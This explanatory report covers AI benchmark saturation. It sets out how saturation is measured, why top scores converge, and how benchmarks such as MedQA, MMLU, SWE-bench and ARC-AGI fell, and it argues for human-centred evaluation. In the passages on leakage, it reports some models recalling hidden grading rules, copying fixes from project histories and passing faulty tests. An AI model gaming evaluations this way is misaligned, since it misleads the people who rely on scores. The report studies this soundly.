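# Benchmark Saturation and the Case for Human-Centred Evaluation of AI

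## Benchmarks, kinds of AI model, and the claim to be examined

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. As models improve, the best ones all score near the top of the scale, and researchers can no longer use the benchmark to tell them apart. They call this saturation. Human-centred evaluation instead studies what people achieve with an AI system, how they work with it, or how it affects them. Researchers have several reasons for wanting more of it. One possible reason is durability, since a question about people might keep its meaning as the technology changes.

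### From an exam question to a leaderboard

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four components: a problem that defines what the model must predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score.

MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, has all four. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected its questions from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. One of the English questions describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days. It gives his recent sexual history, diabetes, temperature, pulse and urine test results, which show white blood cells but no blood or protein. It then asks for the most likely cause and offers four options: *Chlamydia trachomatis* (the correct answer),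 lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis. The model is scored only on which option it picks.

The English part of MedQA holds 12,723 such questions. Jin and colleagues split them at random into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for tuning during development, and 1,273 for the test set, which a model should not see before it is tested. The score is the percentage of test questions answered correctly. Blind guessing among four options would score about 25%. The best system Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 scored 36.7%, or about 467 questions.

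According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, an average of this kind estimates how often the model would be right on new questions from the same source, provided that the model has not trained on the test questions, the questions are independent draws from that source, and there are enough of them. Current models may not meet the first condition, because they train on vast crawls of the web and evaluators usually do not know what was in them. MedQA, for example, has been public since 2020. Any broader conclusion, such as that a high-scoring model would be useful to a patient, needs further argument.

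The last component is the leaderboard. Vals AI, an outside testing company, ran *MedQA* on its own sample of 2,000 questions, and its leaderboard lists 95 entries. GPT 3.5, an early chat model from OpenAI, is near the bottom at 58.47%. The top three are OpenAI's o1 at 96.52%, OpenAI's GPT 5.1 at 96.38%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 96.37%. The gap between first and second place is about three questions, which luck alone could produce. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

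### What the scores are for

The oldest use of a benchmark is to rank models. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that rankings are benchmarks' main contribution to science. His evidence comes from image recognition in the 2010s. A model's accuracy on one set of pictures was a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the models ranked in much the same order on each. If Hardt is right, saturation is a serious loss, because a saturated benchmark still gives accuracy figures but no longer reliably ranks the top models.

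Companies use benchmark scores to sell their models. Hardt describes chief executives telling shareholders how their company's model did on MMLU, a test of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025.

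Developers also use scores when making decisions about release. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, point to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and to the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, another leading developer. In these documents, the two companies propose using evaluations to monitor for misuse and catastrophic risk. Evaluations include benchmarks and exercises in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour.

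Regulators also use the word "evaluation". The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", which technical tools are supposed to establish. One of those duties is to evaluate the model for systemic risks. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, observe that the Act thus uses one term both for measuring what a model can do and for finding out what harm it might cause. A test that does one of these well may do the other poorly. A business that wants to adopt AI has a third purpose, which is to find out whether the system can take over particular tasks in its own organisation. Ibrahim and colleagues write that outsiders have little view of how laboratories and governments use evaluations when making decisions, so it is hard to say how much any of these parties relies on the results.

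### Four kinds of model

The models being tested have changed in kind as well as in quality. A plain language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across enormous amounts of writing, so it continues whatever text it is given. To get an answer, a user supplies text that the answer would naturally follow. Chat models came next. Developers train a language model further on people's judgements of which replies are better, so that it responds to a question instead of just continuing it. Reasoning models compute at length before they answer. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international expert report, describes them as generating several possible outcomes and comparing them before settling on one. Agents act over many steps. Software around the model, called a scaffold, gives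 it tools such as a search engine or a command line, returns the results, and lets it continue until the task is finished. These kinds overlap, and a single current model can chat, reason and act as an agent. A change of paradigm is a move by the leading models from one kind to the next.

Vals AI tested several models on MedQA with and without extended reasoning, and the effect on their scores varied. xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored 75.36% without extended reasoning and 92.07% with it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 improved less, from 93.16% to 95.88%, and one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did very slightly worse with reasoning. MedQA is poorly suited to testing agents. An exam question with four options takes only one step to answer, so a high score would be weak evidence that an agent can carry out a long piece of work.

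### An exam question and a worried person

MedQA is a static evaluation, meaning it scores a model's outputs in isolation, without a person using the model. In the question about the 27-year-old man, somebody has already examined him, run the urine test and decided which parts of his history to include.

Suppose a man with the same complaint asks the same model about it at home. He has no urine test results. He may leave out the sexual encounter that a doctor would want to know about, because he is embarrassed or sees no connection, and the model may not ask. He then has to interpret the reply and choose between going to an emergency room, making an appointment with his doctor, and waiting to see if the pain goes away. An evaluation that scores whether he chooses well is human-centred. The model could answer the exam question correctly and the man could still stay at home with an untreated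 infection.

There is evidence that the difference affects both what people tell the model and what they conclude from its answers. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google study in which 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app described their own symptoms to an AI system. Each person was randomly assigned one of five versions. One left users to volunteer information, while the other four asked follow-up questions or kept the conversation going for a minimum number of turns. Diagnostic accuracy was on average about 28% higher in those four. The versions differed in their instructions, so the gain came from how the system drew information out of people, which exam questions written in advance cannot measure. However, Breda and colleagues scored the system's diagnosis, not what the person concluded from it.

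Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, gave 600 people in Germany without professional medical training a description of a real patient's symptoms and asked how urgent the case was: emergency care, a doctor's appointment, or treatment at home. Participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and answered again. The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice but was essentially unchanged with ChatGPT's, at 54.8% before and 54.2% after. Participants read replies that the researchers had obtained beforehand, so the result covers how people use advice but not the conversation that would normally precede it. The averages also don't show whether ChatGPT's advice was no better than the participants' own judgement or was good but ignored.

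Kopka and colleagues collected these answers in March 2024, and ChatGPT has changed a great deal since, so their figure is a poor guide to what a current model would do for the same people. But researchers could just as easily study whether people judge urgency better after seeing a current model's advice.

### The claim

The case for human-centred evaluation as a lasting replacement for benchmarks, or a companion to them, rests mainly on this contrast between a result that goes out of date and a question that does not. The full claim is as follows.

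1. Benchmarks saturate: as models improve, the best ones come to score alike.
2. Evaluation built on people's use of AI stays usable when the kind of model changes.
3. Such evaluation works best with methods from psychology and the social sciences.

Saturation is the best documented of these. Akhtar and colleagues found it in nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they analysed, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes new benchmarks as appearing and falling "with clockwork regularity". But saturation is uneven. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that the best score on the American questions in MedQA rose from 60.2% in 2022 to 94.7%, but finds two other medical benchmarks unsaturated. On one of them, PubMedQA, the best score rose only from 81.2% to 81.6% in the three years to 2026.

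Some researchers also openly argue for borrowing from the social sciences. Burden and colleagues describe a family of evaluations that resemble clinical trials, in which some people get AI assistance, others do not, and researchers compare how the two groups do. Such work is rare. In their sample of more than 125 papers, 72 were benchmarking papers and four were studies of real-world impact. Ibrahim and colleagues want evaluators to use tested psychological questionnaires and records of what people do during and after a conversation. Freiesleben and Zezulka draw their account of benchmarks from psychologists' decades-long debate about what can be concluded from a test score.

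However, none of these authors bases the case for human-centred evaluation on durability. Ibrahim and colleagues are concerned with harms such as manipulation and emotional dependence, which build up over many conversations and which a test of single replies cannot detect. Their argument would hold even if no benchmark had ever saturated. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) recommends evaluations in which people and models work together, arguing that existing benchmarks too often resemble academic exams. The complaint is older than the current generation of models. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Lee, Srivastava and colleagues had people use four language models, three of them variants of OpenAI's GPT-3, for tasks such as crossword puzzles and summarising. People did not always do better with the model that performed better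 on its own.

The idea that human-centred evaluation may outlast benchmarks is therefore, for now, a conjecture inferred from this work. There are reasons to doubt it. Burden and colleagues warn that studies with people move more slowly than AI does, so a model may be out of use before its results arrive. These studies can also saturate. If nearly everyone who asks an AI system about their symptoms goes to the right place for care, whichever system they ask, the study will distinguish the best systems no better than MedQA does now.

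## What saturation is, how it is measured and what predicts it

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching its ceiling, the highest score that seems attainable. The three leading models on Vals AI's MedQA leaderboard illustrate both conditions, since they are within about three questions of one another and all score above 96%. If the best models are indistinguishable but still well short of the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

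The difference matters because stagnation can end. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles on which models had similar scores until new kinds of model widened the gaps. A saturated benchmark is unlikely to recover like this, because even a much better model could hardly score any higher.

Saturation is also different from human-level performance. Many benchmarks have no human score, or have several that different groups measured in inconsistent ways. Even where a good human score exists, a benchmark can remain useful after models pass it. If experts score 80% and three models score 84%, 90% and 96%, the benchmark still ranks the models. Saturation also does not mean that models have mastered the task, since they could reach the ceiling by memorising the answers.

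Not everyone defines saturation this way. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when more than half of the models tested exceed 80% accuracy. By that rule SNIPS, in which models sort smart-home commands into seven types, is saturated, because 32 of 41 models exceed 80%. The rule counts weak models as well as strong ones, so it can apply even when the best model is far ahead of the second best. The same scores can therefore make a benchmark saturated under one definition but not another.

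### From two scores to an index

Akhtar and colleagues turn their definition into a number between 0 and 1. The calculation starts from the standard error, which measures how far a score would typically move if the benchmark's authors had drawn a different set of equally suitable questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for questions marked right or wrong, where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions:

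SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n )

A score of 95% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions, n, in this calculation with an effective size, n^α, so that benchmark size doesn't affect the result too strongly. The exponent α is between 0 and 1 and is normally 0.5, which makes the effective size the square root of n. A benchmark of 1,000 questions then counts as having about 32, and the standard error rises to 3.9 points.

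They then compare the best model, with score s₁, to the fifth best, with score s₅:

1. The standard error of the gap is SE_gap = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n^α + s₅(1 − s₅)/n^α ).
2. The gap relative to its noise is R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap.
3. The saturation index is S = exp(−R²).

S equals 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues sort the results into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above). They also give a significance test that treats the two models as statistically alike if R is below 1.96, the conventional 95% threshold.

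Suppose the best model scores 95% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions and the fifth best scores 93%. The result depends heavily on α:

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of questions | 31.6 | 1,000 |
| Standard error of the gap | 5.97 points | 1.06 points |
| R | 0.34 | 1.88 |
| S | 0.89 (high) | 0.03 (low) |

With α = 1, the ordinary formula, saturation is "low". Yet R is under 1.96, so an analyst could not say with the usual confidence that the first model is better than the fifth. With α = 0.5, the label can overstate saturation. The fifth model could drop to 91.2%, almost four points behind the first, and the benchmark would still count as highly saturated. Under the ordinary formula, a gap that large is about 3.4 standard errors, which would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

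### How much noise there really is

Benchmark questions often come in groups, which is an independent reason to use an effective size below n, but it justifies a much milder reduction than α = 0.5, which treats 1,000 questions as carrying only as much information as 32. The reduction also differs from benchmark to benchmark. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. When Miller corrected for this using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP became about three times larger, equivalent to having roughly 1,000 independent questions. Under the square-root rule, the effective size would be 98. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction raised the standard error by only about a tenth.

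Even the ordinary formula probably overstates the noise, because it treats the two models' scores as independent when both models answer the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises both scores and leaves the gap about the same. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which takes the difference between the models' scores on each question and calculates the standard error from those differences. The more the two models tend to miss the same questions, the more noise this removes.

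Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated how much pairing and averaging reduce the gap in scores needed to tell two models apart. Pairing compares the models question by question, which reduces the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging over many answers to each question reduces the noise from the model, which can answer differently on each run. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, two models that each get about half the problems right must differ by 11 percentage points before an ordinary comparison finds a significant difference. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

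Better statistics can therefore separate some models that look tied on a leaderboard, without any new questions. But this requires every model's result on every question, whereas Akhtar and colleagues worked from the total scores on public leaderboards. And if two models both answer nearly every question correctly every time, there are hardly any differences to analyse.

### The study of 60 benchmarks

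Akhtar and colleagues used their index to find out how common saturation is and which kinds of benchmark it affects. They began with the 190 benchmarks named in developers' reports and kept those that appeared in at least five reports, did not involve images or sound, and had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard. They found two more by searching highly cited papers. They then added benchmarks of kinds that were still scarce in the sample, such as multilingual ones, so that they could compare groups.

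This gave 60 benchmarks, including MedQA and MMLU. A team of 23 researchers recorded each one's properties, including its release date, size, languages, answer format, known faults and who wrote the questions. A second person reviewed every entry. The team also recorded the five best scores on each benchmark. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, these ranged from 99.2% for OpenAI's o3 to 98.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

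The index was high or very high for 29 of the 60, and very high for 14 of those. Akhtar and colleagues then compared benchmarks with different properties:

- **Age.** Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60.
- **Size.** Benchmarks with more questions had lower indices.
- **Private test data.** Benchmarks that keep their questions or answers hidden were about as saturated as public ones.
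- **Answer format.** The 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options did not differ meaningfully from the 31 that ask for a free answer. The two groups were of similar age.
- **Language.** The 44 English-only benchmarks were saturated more often than the 16 multilingual ones, but they were also older, at 48.9 months on average against 32.9. Akhtar and colleagues put the difference down to age.
- **Expert curation.** Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. Two of them, ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, were still unsaturated after years of use.

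Much-cited benchmarks had higher saturation indices, but the association was no longer significant once Akhtar and colleagues allowed for age. When they included all the properties in one statistical model, age and size had the most consistent associations with saturation. They conclude that saturation comes mainly from long exposure and limited measuring power, and that hiding the test data or changing the answer format does little to prevent it.

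### How far the findings depend on the index

The finding about size is partly built in. Putting the steps of the calculation together gives

S = exp( −(s₁ − s₅)² × n^α / [ s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅) ] )

so if the scores stay the same, a larger n always produces a lower S. Take the scores of 95% and 93% again, with α = 0.5. On 100 questions S is 0.97, which is very high. On 14,042 questions, the size of MMLU, it is 0.66, which is only moderate. The models are equally far apart in both cases. It is true that a longer test measures more precisely, and a good index should reflect that. But the association between size and saturation would appear even if size had no effect at all on how closely models' scores bunch together, so it cannot count as a separate discovery about benchmarks.

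The index also omits half of the definition of saturation, because no term in its formula measures how close scores are to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as their estimate of the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling, whatever it scores. As a result, in their own examples, LiveBench, whose questions are regularly replaced, has a higher index (0.99) than MATH-500 (0.92), although the best models score about 79% on LiveBench and 98% to 99% on MATH-500. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as stagnated.

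For the same gap between models, the formula even gives a higher index to scores in the middle of the range than to scores near 100%, because mid-range scores are noisier. On 1,000 questions, a gap between 51% and 49% gives 0.98, while a gap between 95% and 93% gives 0.89. This is statistically correct, but it is the wrong direction for separating saturation from stagnation. The 29 "saturated" benchmarks are those whose leading models have similar scores, and an unknown number of them have stagnated instead.

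Some benchmarks have a ceiling below 100%, so a score well below 100% does not prove stagnation. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that every task has a maximum reliability, set by how much of the right answer can be worked out from the question. The problem fully determines a proof or a sum, but a good short story also depends on the reader's taste, which the instructions do not contain, so no model could match the preferred answer every time.

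Majumdar applied the same saturation index to four types of benchmark. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Of the writing benchmarks, all but one were highly saturated, and most had top scores well below the maximum. Two question-answering benchmarks with ambiguous questions were also highly saturated. Majumdar's theory predicts this pattern, but stagnation would also produce it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need an independent estimate of the best possible score, for instance from how often expert judges agree.

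The result for private test data is based on only four of the 60 benchmarks, so reclassifying one of them would change the private benchmarks' saturation rate by 25 percentage points. With so few, the study could easily miss even a strong protective effect. It gives no good reason to believe that keeping test data private protects a benchmark from saturation, but it is too small to rule that out.

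The age trend is also weak. Akhtar and colleagues report that the raw differences between age groups were not statistically significant. The trend was clearer in the combined model, which explained about 88% of the variation in the index, but that model had many predictors and was fitted to only 60 benchmarks. One of the predictors, size, is also part of the formula for the index. If the average index rises by only 0.09 between the youngest and the oldest benchmarks, a 16-month difference in average age should not explain much of the language difference.

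Finally, a benchmark's bin can depend heavily on the value of α, as Akhtar and colleagues' five case studies illustrate. The first four columns below come from their figures, and the last two show the results of the same calculation with α = 1.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | S, α = 0.5 | S, α = 1 | R, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) | 1.40 |
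| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) | 0.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | under 0.01 (very low) | 2.88 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | under 0.01 (very low) | 4.15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | under 0.01 (very low) | 8.70 |

All five benchmarks change bins. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, is the oddest case. With α = 0.5 its R is 1.23, so its first and fifth models would be statistically indistinguishable under the significance test, despite a gap of more than eleven points on 2,500 questions. Akhtar and colleagues still describe it, sensibly, as having strong discriminative power.

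Raising α can only lower the index, so the ordinary formula would give at most 29 highly saturated benchmarks, and probably far fewer. A more useful figure would be the number of benchmarks on which the first and fifth models don't differ significantly by the ordinary test, adjusted for grouped questions where needed. Two of the five benchmarks in the table, MATH-500 and LiveBench, meet this criterion. Leading models probably bunch together on many well-known benchmarks, but the figure of nearly half is an artefact of one particular setting. The list of what does and doesn't protect a benchmark is best treated as hypotheses.

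### Why the best scores converge

Akhtar and colleagues discuss several possible causes of saturation. The models may have mastered the task, developers may have optimised them for a test that never changes, the test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the benchmark may be too short or too easy to detect real differences between models. These causes can all operate at once, and they have different implications for anyone relying on the score.

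*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes optimisation from leakage. In optimisation, a developer trains a model on questions similar to those in the benchmark, or tunes it to the benchmark's answer format, without using the test questions. In leakage, the test questions are in the training data, so the model can recall the answers.

To detect leakage, the researchers gave four publicly available plain language models a few solved examples and one test question, and let each model continue writing after it had answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, along with its answer, when neither had been in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, including a spelling mistake in one of them.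 DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. Copying this exact has few explanations other than training on the test questions. A model that doesn't recite a question under these conditions may still have trained on it.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, falling from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points. The adjusted scores show how much of each original score came from questions without detected leakage. They are not estimates of true ability, since ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to under 4%, and it could surely have solved many of those problems without having seen them.

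Optimisation is harder to detect because it leaves no copied text. One approach is to alter familiar tasks slightly and see whether scores fall. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated such a test with 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code other researchers had changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may also have made the tasks harder, which could explain part of each drop. Kimi scored higher on both versions, so the ranking of the two models stayed the same although both scores fell.

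Leakage is sometimes visible in a model's own reasoning. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden grading test checks whether each voice stays within a certain range, but the instructions do not mention any ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges correctly. When solving tasks normally, it mentioned apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

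Leakage does not always change which model ranks first. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on the original questions of four benchmarks and on paraphrases of them. A model that had memorised the wording should do better on the originals. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. The method could detect leakage, since one of the models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions fell 17 places on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the wording changed.

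These results are compatible with ERNIE's fall from first to last. Leakage changes the ranking of models only when some have seen much more of the test than others, and Xiao and Cheng found little sign of that in their sample. But they sampled older models, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so their results are a weak guide to models released in late 2026.

Whether leakage is even or uneven across models also affects saturation. If every leading model has memorised the test, they all approach the ceiling together and the benchmark saturates. If only one has, it pulls ahead of the rest and the benchmark looks less saturated than it should. Scores may therefore not reflect ability even when the saturation index is low.

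Limited measuring power is the easiest cause to examine directly. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined it by testing twelve models on a benchmark of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve answered 143 of the questions correctly and none answered another 5 correctly, so 36.5% of the benchmark did not distinguish between any of the models. A group of 134 questions accounted for more than two-thirds of the differences between models. Adding more questions that every good model can answer would make such a benchmark longer but not much better at ranking models.

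The study of 60 benchmarks can distinguish very few of these causes, because it has only one snapshot of top scores for each benchmark, along with the benchmark's age and other properties. An older benchmark has had more time to leak, developers have had more time to optimise for it, and models have had more time to become good at the task, all of which would produce the same age trend. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not identify the mechanism, although they favour repeated optimisation against a fixed target as the explanation.

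Release dates alone cannot show whether leakage raised a score, because newer models are both more exposed to benchmarks and more capable. Xiao and Cheng first tried to compare models released before a benchmark with models released after it, since only the later ones could have trained on it. In one dataset of twelve models, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no earlier model to compare against. In a larger dataset, the earlier models were few, old and weak, and the estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K was positive or negative depending on how they averaged the questions.

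Separating the causes requires experiments with the questions. If models score as well on freshly written questions of the same kind and difficulty, leakage is not the main explanation. If they also score as well when the format and details change, narrow optimisation becomes less likely and mastery more likely. If a paired comparison or a longer test reveals a gap between models that had seemed tied, the original comparison was too imprecise to detect it.

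### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself. If a benchmark measures a clearly defined ability well and the best models all score near its true ceiling, the most natural explanation is that they have learned to do the task. A driving theory test still works when most well-prepared candidates pass, because its purpose is to check that drivers know the rules rather than to rank the best of them.

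A saturated benchmark can still show whether a model meets a buyer's required standard, provided the questions have not leaked and represent the work the buyer has in mind. It can also show that a new version of a model has become worse at something earlier versions did reliably. But it can't help the buyer choose between two models that both pass.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 40 had documented problems such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or leaked data. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation on such a benchmark the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about what models can do has been settled. They see a particular danger for regulators, who often cannot update their lists of approved tests as quickly as the tests go out of date.

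## How successive benchmarks fell as models changed

Some benchmarks stay useful for five years and others for less than one. The best score on a benchmark has tended either to climb steadily as developers improve existing kinds of model, or to stay low for years and then jump when a new kind arrives.

### The survey of 3,765 benchmarks

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results from 2008 to mid-2021 for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision. They then followed the record score on each benchmark over time. Only 654 benchmarks had at least five records spread over at least a year. These gave 1,079 curves, because some benchmarks use more than one measure, and a clustering program sorted the curves by shape:

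- 460 (43%) rose continuously.
- 378 (35%) rose early and then levelled off.
- 241 (22%) stayed flat for a long time and then rose sharply.

The program compared only shapes, so it could not distinguish a benchmark on which progress stopped at 40% from one on which it stopped at 98%. The 35% therefore includes saturated benchmarks, stagnated ones, and ones that researchers lost interest in. Ott and colleagues estimated that their source, the online repository Papers With Code, held about a third of all record results, so some of the flat stretches may be gaps in the data.

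They concluded that progress was hard to predict and prone to sudden bursts. Their data end before chat models, reasoning models and agents came into wide use, so they could not connect the bursts to those changes. Akhtar and colleagues have since made that connection for stagnated benchmarks. The score histories of a few well-known benchmarks show when a new kind of model raises scores and when it doesn't.

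### Exam questions: MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU scores climbed steadily through 2023. According to Codesota, a site that tracks benchmark records, GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in September 2020. Chinchilla, a model from Google DeepMind, reached 67.5% in March 2022, GPT-4 reached 86.4% a year later, and Google's Gemini Ultra reached 90% in December 2023. None of these was a reasoning model or an agent. Since then, the record has risen only 2.4 points, to 92.4%.

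MMLU-Pro followed in 2024 and was harder than MMLU because it removed trivial questions and offered ten answers instead of four. LLM Stats, another tracking site, reports that accuracy fell by 16% to 33% as a result. If those are percentage points, a model that scored about 89% on MMLU, as the leaders did in mid-2024, would have scored at most about 73% on MMLU-Pro. The highest MMLU-Pro score on the site is now 89.6%, from Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max, which is about where the top MMLU scores were at the end of 2023.

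*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) raised the difficulty much further. Fortune (2025) reported that the leading reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, scored roughly 9%. Within weeks of the exam's release in January 2025, OpenAI's deep research agent scored 26.6%. By June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, had measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 53%.

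The highest score found on Humanity's Last Exam for late 2026 is 74.2%, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports for that model with tools. The same page lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%. Two leading models are 17 points apart, so the benchmark has not saturated after almost two years.

### Software: SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench tests agents on real programming problems, taken from past reports in open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code as it stood at the time, and must write a change that fixes the problem. It passes if the changed code passes a set of hidden tests. Codesota lists a score of 1.96% for Anthropic's Claude 2 when the benchmark launched in October 2023.

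OpenAI suspected that some of the tasks were unfair, and in August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them with the best open-source scaffold. By early 2026 the record was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved. OpenAI judged that 59.4% of these tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Some hidden tests, for instance, required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

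OpenAI considered about 82 tasks in SWE-bench Verified faulty, so a model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%. Yet Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September 2026, and the fifth-ranked model at 95.4%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 faulty ones.

Memorisation is probably part of the explanation. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Newer models may also be better at guessing what a project's maintainers would have wanted, and the audit may have been too harsh. In any case, Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated.

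The choice of scaffold now affects scores more than the choice among the leading models. On the same leaderboard, GPT 5.5 scores 82.6% with a minimal scaffold and 76.4% with OpenAI's own Codex. This 6.2-point gap is almost four times the gap between the first and fifth models.

SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement in February 2026, lost its credibility before it saturated. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the company's audit found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding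 test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

Newer coding benchmarks leave more room for improvement. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2. But replacement benchmarks are hard to make. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have much clearer methods for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

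### ARC-AGI-1 and the first reasoning models

ARC-AGI-1 is the clearest case of a long plateau followed by a jump. Each puzzle in the benchmark, which the AI researcher François Chollet released in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o1 models, reached at most 32%, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it could use about 172 times as much computation.

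ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives Chollet's explanation of what had changed. In his view, earlier language models store a vast number of small procedures learned from human writing and apply whichever one fits the prompt. This works well on tasks that resemble the training data. But each ARC puzzle has its own rule, so the model has no ready-made procedure for it, even if it knows all the steps involved, such as rotating a shape or filling an enclosed area. A reasoning model can combine those steps while it works on the puzzle. Chollet thought that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, probably with another model judging which were promising, but he described this as speculation.

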